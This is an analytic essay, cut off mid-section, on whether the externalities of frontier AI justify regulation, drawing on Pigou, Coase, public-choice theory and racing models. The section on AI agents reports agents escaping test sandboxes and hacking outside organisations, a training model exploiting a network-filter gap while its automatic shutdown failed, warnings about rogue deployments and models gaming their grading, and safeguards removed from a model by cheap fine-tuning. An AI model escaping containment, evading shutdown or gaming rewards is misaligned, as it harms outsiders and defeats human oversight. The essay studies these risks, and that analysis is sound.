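# Is government regulation of advanced AI justified by the risks it imposes on others?

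## What is an externality, and when does it justify a law?

Regulation of advanced AI means legal limits on how frontier developers build, test and release their systems. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. One of the main arguments for regulation is that these companies keep the profits, while part of the possible damage would fall on people who never agreed to bear it. Economists call such harm a negative externality and have long treated it as a reason for the state to intervene. Even many people who distrust government, including some libertarians, accept this argument for air pollution. Whether it also applies to AI depends first on what counts as an externality.

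### Costs and benefits that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision and that the activity's price does not reflect. The English economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea, without using the word, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He described a person A who sells a service to B and in doing so helps or hurts other people, who neither pay for the help nor receive compensation for the hurt. For example, factory smoke dirties a town's washing and damages its buildings, and rabbits kept as game overrun a neighbour's fields. Positive externalities are benefits to others. A lighthouse guides ships whose owners pay no toll, and scientific research, which Pigou thought the most important case, leads to discoveries that its funders cannot charge for. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Production, Consumption, and Externalities*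 reports that, under some conditions, one person's flu shot spares as many as 1.5 other people the flu.

People do too much of an activity when they ignore its costs to others, and too little when they aren't rewarded for its benefits to others. This can happen even when nobody is wicked or stupid. In *Market Failure*, the libertarian economist David Friedman gives the example of five thousand spearmen facing a cavalry charge. If they all stand, most will probably live. But each man does better by running, whatever the rest do, because one spearman is unlikely to decide the battle. So they all run, and most of them die. Economists call this a market failure, even though nobody is buying or selling anything.

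### Losses that do not count

Many losses to outsiders are not failures in this sense. When a Burger King opens in town, the local McDonald's loses money. When supermarkets install self-checkout machines, cashiers' wages fall. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a libertarian column, gives both examples. They are pecuniary externalities, which are effects on others that work only through market prices or wages. Standard economics does not count these as market failures, because somebody else gains what the loser loses. If an old factory sells 100 lamps at $5 each and a new competitor pushes the price down to $4, the factory is $100 poorer and its customers are $100 richer. Pigou used this reasoning against people who wanted railways to compensate canal owners, and against towns that held back electric light to protect their gasworks. More recently, Chicago's taxi firms made a similar claim in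 court after the city let Uber in. Judge Richard Posner rejected it, ruling that they had no property right in future profits.

This weakens the case against AI considerably. A wage cut caused by automation is a price effect, though it matters to the workers affected and there may be good reasons to help them. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but they count some side effects, such as lost payroll taxes and higher spending on social support. They also count the higher electricity bills of people who live near data centres. This seems right where a utility builds capacity for data centres that then use less than forecast, leaving households to pay for idle plant, but it seems unjustified where bills rise only because demand has risen, since the seller gains what the buyer loses.

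Catastrophic risk does not have this problem. If an AI system helps someone make a weapon that kills strangers, no one else gains what the dead have lost. The same is true of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct or stop them. Faivre and Cen list such risks among AI's externalities because private companies take the gains while society and future generations bear the danger.

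Some free-market writers are not sure that AI fits this pattern. Judge Glock (Judge is a first name), research director of the Manhattan Institute think tank, supports the bans on leaded petrol and on the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. But in *Tech Panic, Then and Now* (2025), an AdamSmithWorks interview, Glock said that AI does not at first sight seem to have many externalities. Glock was talking about users, and someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is probably harming no one. The argument for regulating advanced AI, however, is mostly about what developers build.

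### What a small chance of a large harm costs

Unlike smoke, which anyone can see, the worst AI harms have not happened yet, so developers impose a risk of harm on others. Economists value that risk by multiplying the probability of the harm by the size of the loss. If a project earns its owner $10 billion and might do $1 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage exceeds the owner's earnings when the probability is above 1%.

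| Chance of the harm | Expected cost to others | Owner's gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | +$9.9 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion |

If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the project is well worth having, and a law that stopped it would lose $9.9 billion in expected net benefit. If the risk is 1 in 50, the project should not go ahead. The owner gains $10 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to stop at 1 in 50, or even to find out which estimate is correct.

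This simple calculation assumes that the owner bears none of the harm and that nobody else benefits. If customers gained another $15 billion, the project's benefits would outweigh its expected harm even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 50. The calculation also treats that chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $20 billion, which many people would reject if the disaster meant deaths that no payment could make good. Still, much of the disagreement about AI resembles this example, in that two people who agree about everything except the probability of disaster can reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

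### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Pigou wanted the state to close the gap between what an activity earns its owner and what it is worth to society, most obviously with taxes and subsidies. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others, so the owner takes that harm into account. If the project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the tax is $0.1 billion and the owner goes ahead. If the chance is 1 in 50, the tax is $20 billion and the owner drops the project without an official having to forbid it. But somebody has to know the expected harm to set the tax correctly. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative", and in this example a mistake about the odds could make the tax 200 times too high or too low.

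Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, questioned whether the tax was necessary. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, which sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it brings in more than $3. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd is the same size under both rules, and the law determines only who pays whom.

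Coase also thought economists had misdescribed the problem by asking how to restrain the person who does the harm. Protecting crops from cattle means less meat, so somebody loses either way, and he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious loss. Sometimes a fence is cheaper than reducing either cattle or crops, as when four steers would destroy $10 of crops a year and a fence costs $9. As the Fraser Institute (2023) points out, Pigou assumed that the injured party has a right to be free of the harm, whereas Coase thought such rights were often unclear. Stopping an AI project also causes somebody a loss, and that loss should be counted.

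Coasean bargaining, in which those who cause a harm and those who suffer it reach a private agreement, works only if rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, as Coase himself said. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The project with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster has an expected cost of $20 billion, or $2.50 for each of roughly eight billion people. The owner would give it up for anything above $10 billion, or $1.25 each. A bargain could therefore leave everyone better off, but it will never happen. Collecting $1.25 from every person alive would probably cost more than $1.25 a head, and each person does best by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Econlib quotes in its introduction to the economics of politics. Two neighbours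 can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Paying off one owner might also encourage others to announce dangerous projects of their own.

Coase thought government regulation could well work better than bargaining when a harm affects many people, as smoke does. He also thought that doing nothing would often be best, since regulation has costs too, and that economists tended to overrate regulation's benefits.

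### Why a market failure is not enough

Even Pigou thought that a market failure makes only a "prima facie" case for intervention, because public authorities are themselves prone to ignorance, pressure from organised interests and corruption. He put his hopes in expert commissions whose members would serve long terms and be largely insulated from elections.

The public-choice school, which applies economic reasoning to politics, shared this worry but was less hopeful. In a 1969 article that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Harold Demsetz complained that economists compared real markets with an ideal arrangement instead of with other real institutions. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, agreed that externalities make markets fail (ProMarket, 2021), but did not think this should automatically lead to government action, partly because people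 can sometimes devise private solutions.

In *Market Failure and Political Failure*, Buchanan (1988) examined how voters would set a Pigouvian tax. In his example, an industry pollutes, and the public sets a tax on its product by majority vote. One third of voters buy the product, one third suffer from the pollution, and one third do neither. The buyers want no tax, and the sufferers want a tax high enough to shut the industry down. The unaffected voters want whatever tax raises the most money, because they expect a share of it. Their preferred tax falls between the other two, so it wins. The tax that matches the harm is no group's first choice and never wins. The industry may end up smaller than it should be, or it may stay too large, though closer to the right size than it would be without the tax.

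This problem is serious for taxes but less so for rules that raise no money, because unaffected voters then have no revenue to share. Buchanan also found that voters would choose the right tax if everyone suffered equally, bought the same amount of the product and received an equal share of the revenue. A threat to all of humanity comes closer to equal suffering than factory smoke does, but the gains from AI are far from equal.

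Friedman argues that externalities are the exception in markets, where most producers pay for what they use and charge for what they make, but the norm in politics. A lobbyist who wins a favourable law leaves strangers to bear the burden, and a voter who studies the candidates carefully helps millions of people but gets almost nothing in return. He concludes that market failure is, on balance, an argument against government. This has force as a general presumption, but less when a developer imposes a large risk on strangers, because the market's advantage depends on people bearing most of the consequences of their own decisions. Markets and politics are then both working badly, and finding out which is worse requires examining the specific danger and the specific rule. Econlib similarly holds that market failure alone does not justify state action, but that it is lazy to assume politics is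 always wicked and markets always virtuous.

The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* treats the existential risk from AI as an externality, but is pessimistic about the politicians who would have to act on it. A homeowner will repair a roof years before it fails because the repair raises the price of the house, whereas politicians have no comparable way to profit from preventing a distant disaster.

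### Remedies, and two kinds of objector

Governments have gentler and harsher tools for dealing with an externality. A tax puts a price on the risky activity in advance. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards, which works only if victims can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay. Glock, who generally prefers liability to regulation, thinks liability would have been almost impossible to use against leaded petrol, because everybody's exhaust harmed everybody. Disclosure rules require companies to publish what they know about the dangers but let them decide what to do. Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it acts, as drug makers must before they sell a new medicine. A ban forbids the activity altogether. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of the views of 272 experts, suggests in its discussion that regulation,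 liability, compulsory insurance and disclosure could "in principle" make those responsible bear costs that now fall on others.

Libertarians give individual liberty and property great weight and allow the state little beyond protecting them, so they resist such regulation, but their reasons differ. A rights-based libertarian opposes state coercion because it violates people's rights, whatever its results. Many hold to the non-aggression principle, which permits force only against people who start or threaten force against persons or property, and they will ask whether building a risky machine amounts to a threat. A consequentialist libertarian opposes most intervention because it usually has bad results, so evidence about a particular rule can change their mind. This is how Friedman argues in *Market Failure*. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, for instance, accepts a tax or regulation where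 the externality is more than a price effect and the costs of the policy are low enough.

The externality argument for regulating advanced AI therefore has to establish a good deal more than that AI is dangerous. It rests on five claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. AI development imposes a serious risk on people who receive no compensation for it.
2. Companies and private bargains do not correct that risk.
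3. The state may restrict risks of that kind.
4. Some available rule does so without violating rights.
5. That rule does more good than harm.

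## What harms does AI development impose on people who did not agree to them?

Lists of AI's dangers tend to mix very different kinds of harm. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, includes discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, military uses, threats to democracy and, in the worst case, the end of humanity. Only some of these are externalities, since others work only through prices or fall on people who took part in the decision.

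### Losses that arrive through prices

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call-centre employment has fallen 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots, but that does not prove the chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These losses are real but pecuniary, like other losses of pay to automation.

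Higher phone prices are a similar case, although the people who lose out may never have dealt with an AI company. Data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) reports IDC's forecast that the average smartphone price will rise about 29% in 2026, and that there will be about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Someone who can no longer afford a phone has lost something important, but the extra money goes to the chip makers. Anyone who wanted to tax AI for this would also have to tax every industry that outbids another for steel, land or engineers. Whether being outcompeted can violate someone's rights is a separate question.

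### Losses that nobody else gains

Pollution from generating electricity for data centres is an externality in the strict sense, like factory smoke. But a gas-fired power station does the same damage per unit of electricity whether it supplies a data centre or an aluminium smelter. A rule on power-station emissions would deal with the problem more directly than a rule on AI models, so pollution adds little to the case for regulating frontier developers in particular.

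The models themselves could also harm outsiders if they were used for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If a criminal used such a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients would suffer even if they had never used AI. The hospital can also use this ability to find and repair its own flaws first, and that benefit to outsiders has to be weighed against the danger.

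Some of the worst harms so far come more from how other people use AI than from what AI companies build. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues that fear of an AI apocalypse distracts from damage that is already happening. One example is the bombing of an elementary school in Iran, which killed more than 100 children and which Grossman blames on the US military's over-reliance on AI targeting. Others are an insurer that allegedly used an error-prone model to deny claims, and chatbots that have encouraged people to kill themselves. The children had no part in any decision, so their deaths are an externality, although an army chose the target. The patients had a contract with their insurer, and the chatbot users had chosen the product. Contract law and product liability already exist for such cases, and whether they work well enough is a separate question from how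 AI harms people who never agreed to the risk.

| Harm | Who loses | Externality in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost call-centre jobs | Workers | No, because employers and customers gain |
| Dearer phones | Buyers | No, because chip makers gain |
| Dangerous advice from a chatbot | Mainly the user | Mostly no, though the user's family are outsiders |
| Pollution from data-centre power | People near power stations | Yes, but not specific to AI |
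| Cyberattacks | Owners and users of the systems attacked | Yes |
| Help with weapons | The weapon's victims | Yes |
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | Yes |

The argument for regulating developers depends mostly on the last three harms in the table, which are also the hardest to measure.

### What AI agents have already done to outsiders

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) lists several cases from 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other people's systems during training or testing. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities did not hear of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read individual patients' records. In July another incident compromised accounts across four services, including Hugging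 Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The damage seems to have been modest, but it affected people who had not chosen to run the experiments.

OpenAI has described a later case, from 20 September 2026, in which it was training a research model to answer questions by searching an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used it to contact a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI admitted in its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that "our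 safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

OpenAI then halted all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company abandoned the training run in question and planned a new one.

A person could stop the model and did, so this was not loss of control. The model was apparently trying to answer the question it had been set, and no one has reported any harm from its conversation with the chatbot. The incident is better evidence about the company than about the model's intentions. OpenAI had relied on a network block, an alarm and an automatic shutdown, and only the alarm worked. It has since taken frontier training off the live internet, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)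 says the company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A sceptic can fairly call this ordinary learning from a small mistake. People who fear loss of control reply that a more capable model might not leave a company time to learn from its mistakes.

In the first half of 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it.

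### How much do models help someone who wants to make a weapon?

Arbel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers at MIT asked a model to help them obtain a deadly influenza virus. The model, which Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million, had safeguards against such requests and refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave them step-by-step advice. The experiment shows that safeguards offer little protection once anyone can download and alter the model. But Arbel and colleagues point out that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

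*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of some of the practical work, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best evidence against the claim that chatbots had by then enabled amateurs to make biological weapons, and it deserves more weight than frightening chatbot conversations.

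The trial does not settle the matter for late 2026. The models it tested are more than a year old, and trained biologists might benefit from them more than novices did. A trial with 153 people can also miss a small effect, and even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters a great deal if the attack could kill millions. People do try to build weapons with AI. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, a September 2026 column by Marc Hyden, mentions that Anthropic had recently caught foreign adversaries trying to do so with its technology. Hyden takes this as a sign that companies' own precautions work, which is reasonable for the attempts they caught.

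### AI that speeds up AI research

Many of the most worrying forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

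Estimates of that figure range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

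Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what it would imply if models were improving twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra argues that models improve through more computing power for training and better methods of using it. If computing power is still growing at its old rate, better methods must account for the whole difference, so they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

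Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which in a standard economic formula looks like this:

new methods = √(research work) × √(computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments does not speed up, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that if gains like this keep compounding, they will lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

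The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast, the same steps imply only about three times as much research work, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If it is 1.1 times as fast, they imply less than one and a half times as much. METR's range therefore includes both a modest improvement in office software and the start of an unprecedented change.

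Faster progress brings forward cures and defences as well as weapons, so it is not a harm in itself. It becomes dangerous if the ability to control AI systems improves more slowly than the systems do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

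### How far the estimates spread

Some of the highest risk estimates come from people who have worked on these systems. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hyden of the R Street Institute quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Both estimates are personal judgements rather than calculations that others could repeat.

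Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts from METR's estimate and extrapolates much as Cotra does. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks that this may be less than a year away and that, at such a speed, it would probably kill everyone. METR's data support the timing to some extent, but the claim that it would probably kill everyone needs a separate argument about whether people could control the result.

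Older forecasts were usually lower. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) made estimates, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the AI experts' figure was several times higher. These forecasts predate the events of 2026, so they are mainly useful for showing that people could argue over the same evidence for months and still disagree.

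The most developed sceptical view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Self-driving cars, they add, took two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been unsafe.

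This argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies themselves, which can adopt a new model the day they finish training it and do much of their work in software. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the speed of research hardly matters, because they think the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. The incidents of 2026 count against this view, since the agents that broke into outside systems did so during training and tests. But none of those incidents came close to a catastrophe, which supports their view.

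The two authors also say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to put numbers on probabilities. Someone can agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster, just as a homeowner expects no fire this year but buys insurance. Their essay is therefore a weaker answer to the externality argument than it first appears, because that argument depends on the unlikely outcomes.

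Hyden argues from past predictions of the end of the world, such as the one some readers of the Mayan calendar made for 2012, and thinks AI may be the latest false alarm. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who announce the end of the world, but the record can contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. It also matters who is making the prediction and why. Readers of the Mayan calendar had no way to measure what they feared, whereas METR can test whether an agent escapes from a closed computer system.

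Other sceptics say that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost worthless, and that experts tend to exaggerate the dangers in their own field. The first objection weakens low and high estimates for 2100 equally, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's three-year forecast. The second is plausible, since people who are frightened of AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Grossman goes further and compares their certainty to religious devotion. But many of the people giving the warnings have money or careers tied to AI, which would normally lead them to play down the dangers.

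No one can average these views into a single trustworthy number. Still, the superforecasters' 0.4% is one of the lower estimates in this debate, and with eight billion people alive it means 32 million expected deaths. That figure covers all AI development until the end of the century. A single company is responsible only for the risk it adds, which may be small if a rival would have built the same system a month later. To dismiss the danger altogether, a skeptic has to show that the risk is far below 0.4%, not just that the higher estimates are guesswork.

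### Is a risk already a cost?

Some critics make the more basic objection that an AI catastrophe is only a prediction and has not yet harmed anyone. It seems odd to charge a company for something that may never happen.

A danger is separate from anyone's estimate of it. The objection is right that nobody becomes less safe when a researcher raises an estimate from 10% to 20%, but people often pay to get rid of the danger itself. Suppose 1,000 families each live next to a workshop full of explosives. Each house is worth $400,000, and each workshop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing up in any given year. A company that insures all the houses expects to replace one a year, so it must charge each family at least $400. In a typical year, 999 families see no explosion, but each is still $400 poorer because of the workshop next door.

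A family that goes without insurance saves the $400 but bears the risk itself. When it sells the house, a buyer who knows about the explosives will offer less. Governments also put a money value on small risks of death when they decide whether a safer road is worth building. The workshop owners have therefore imposed a cost from the first day, and if they pay nothing towards it, their prices do not reflect it. An AI developer that exposes strangers to a real chance of catastrophe also imposes a cost on them from the first day.

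Insurance is less useful for estimating the size of the harm. An insurer knows from past claims how often workshops explode, and it can spread the losses over many separate accidents. An AI catastrophe has no past claims and could hit every policyholder at once. In the worst case, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Estimates of the harm therefore have to rely on the disputed forecasts and the evidence behind them.

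People can object that AI companies are putting them at risk only if the risk is real. If the systems turned out to be harmless, people would have suffered over a danger that never existed, and their complaint would be against whoever frightened them. Finding out requires someone to examine the systems, and at present the companies largely decide how much outsiders see. The public learned about the failed shutdown from OpenAI's own report, and Anthropic chose which of METR's evidence to redact.

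## Why do competing AI companies not limit the danger themselves?

The people who run AI companies would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so it may seem that the danger is not external to them and that they need no law to make them careful. This objection is serious because, unlike a factory owner who can move upwind of the smoke, they could not move away from an AI system that people everywhere had lost control of.

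Still, a company with 5,000 employees makes up less than one millionth of humanity, so if it counts only its own people's lives, it leaves out nearly all the deaths. Its owners and employees, meanwhile, keep the profits. Some of them may accept a 2% chance of dying for a fortune or a place in history, but they would also be imposing that risk on eight billion people without their consent.

Many executives no doubt care about strangers too, but competition weakens that motive because holding back does little good if a rival will build the same system anyway.

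### When the danger drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses simple algebra to show how strong this effect can be. Two rival countries or companies can each deploy the first AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. As an invented example, suppose deploying the system costs $100 billion and it has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy earns $500 billion and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, the disaster costs each rival $3 trillion, no matter who caused it.

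| Expected result | Go first | Let the rival go first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | +$400 billion | 0 |
| Own loss from a disaster | −$600 billion | −$600 billion |
| Cost of deploying | −$100 billion | 0 |
| Total | −$300 billion | −$600 billion |

A company does $300 billion better by going first than by waiting, even though going first loses money and both rivals would be better off if neither deployed anything. The loss from a disaster is the same whether the company goes first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the disaster were twice as bad, going first would lose $900 billion and waiting would lose $1.2 trillion, and the difference would still be $300 billion.

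Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which rational rivals deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region covers any prize between $125 billion and $875 billion, and it widens as the disaster gets worse. A planner who cared about both rivals would count the disaster twice and wait until the prize exceeded $1,625 billion, and even that figure leaves out the harm to people outside the race.

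The incentive to go first grows if each company trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose one company thinks the other's system has only a 70% chance of being safe. Letting the other go first then costs it an expected $900 billion instead of $600 billion, so its advantage from going first doubles and its fear of a disaster becomes a reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each defended their own company's progress as safer than leaving the field to others.

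The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If a rival would wait as long as you do, waiting loses you nothing, rather than $600 billion, and neither company should deploy. Tan acknowledges an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the gain from going first. Tan answers that their model describes rivals deciding whether to start a race, and that this race has already started. That seems right for the last few weeks before a deployment, but over several years rivals can watch each other and react.

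*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this longer kind of race. Two firms choose how fast to improve their systems, while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes that level, both firms face a possible disaster, which becomes more likely the further past it the leader goes. If the risk is low, the firms race forever. If it is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable.

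AI companies weigh a possible disaster against their own profits, so a danger can be too small to stop them even when, for everyone else, it far outweighs the benefits. An opponent of regulation could argue that companies will slow down on their own if AI is very dangerous, and that no law is needed if it isn't, but this argument fails for such dangers. Fudenberg and Koh also find that it is harder for firms to sustain a slower pace of development when they can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. Frontier developers can already do this, because they use their newest models internally before the public has access.

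### Three companies and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) argues that competition would push AI developers to give up safety for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development.

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A company one year ahead of both rivals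 has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Going slower helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the baseline version, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

Now suppose the companies are considering one more month of delay. If all three wait, one of them will still win the prize, and they lose only about 0.25% of what they expect to earn, because the money arrives a month later. A company that waits alone loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% because a rival is now more likely to win. It also gets only a third of the extra safety, since the other two haven't slowed down. Let S be the percentage by which a month's delay at all three companies would raise the chance of survival. Then:

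- all three together should wait if S is more than 0.25%
- one company alone should wait only if S ÷ 3 is more than 2.75%, so S must be more than 8.25%

A company on its own therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would together. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, removes that difference. The effect on the outcome is large:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
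|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan considers two causes of the race: arriving early helps a company win the prize, and each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. Removing only the first cuts the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Removing only the second, so that each company counts all of the danger its own research adds to the industry, cuts it only to 33%. Making companies count all of the danger they create for one another would therefore help a great deal, but much of the race would remain.

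In the model, if every company immediately published its findings about capability, the three would slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on their research. No company could get ahead, and each one's discoveries would speed up all three, so each would bear the full danger it added. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this, because companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that people would use published findings to make weapons, which is a strong reason not to publish everything.

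### How much the numbers prove

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose to use half their computing power on capability. The model contributes the comparison between that row and the others. The exact figures in the later rows depend on the first, so anyone who rejects it has no reason to accept them.

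The common rule in the second row is also close to a ban, since companies under it spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable. They finish within six years only because total computing power in the model doubles every six months, making it almost 3,000 times as large by the end. The third row is closer to something a government might try, and the chance of catastrophe there is still 47%.

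The value of a delay depends largely on what people would learn during it. If they learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only expose them to dangerous systems for longer, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow development.

Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe, which the common rule reduces to 3.8%. If the chance without the rule is below about 12%, the model can't be fitted to the assumed 50%. With so little danger to fear, the companies would go past 50% out of impatience for the profits, even if a head start were worth nothing. The fit also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months.

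Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. These suggest that many researchers would put the risk at a level where this model does not fit, although the estimates are not for an 18-month sprint, which would presumably be more dangerous. The model is even less useful to someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%. Whichever estimate is right, each company ignores part of the danger and fears losing its place, but the size of the benefit from a common rule depends on the estimate.

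The common rule in the model is the one that would be best for the companies. It leaves out the lives of outsiders, which would favour going slower, and the benefits to customers, which would favour going faster.

### More competitors, more speed

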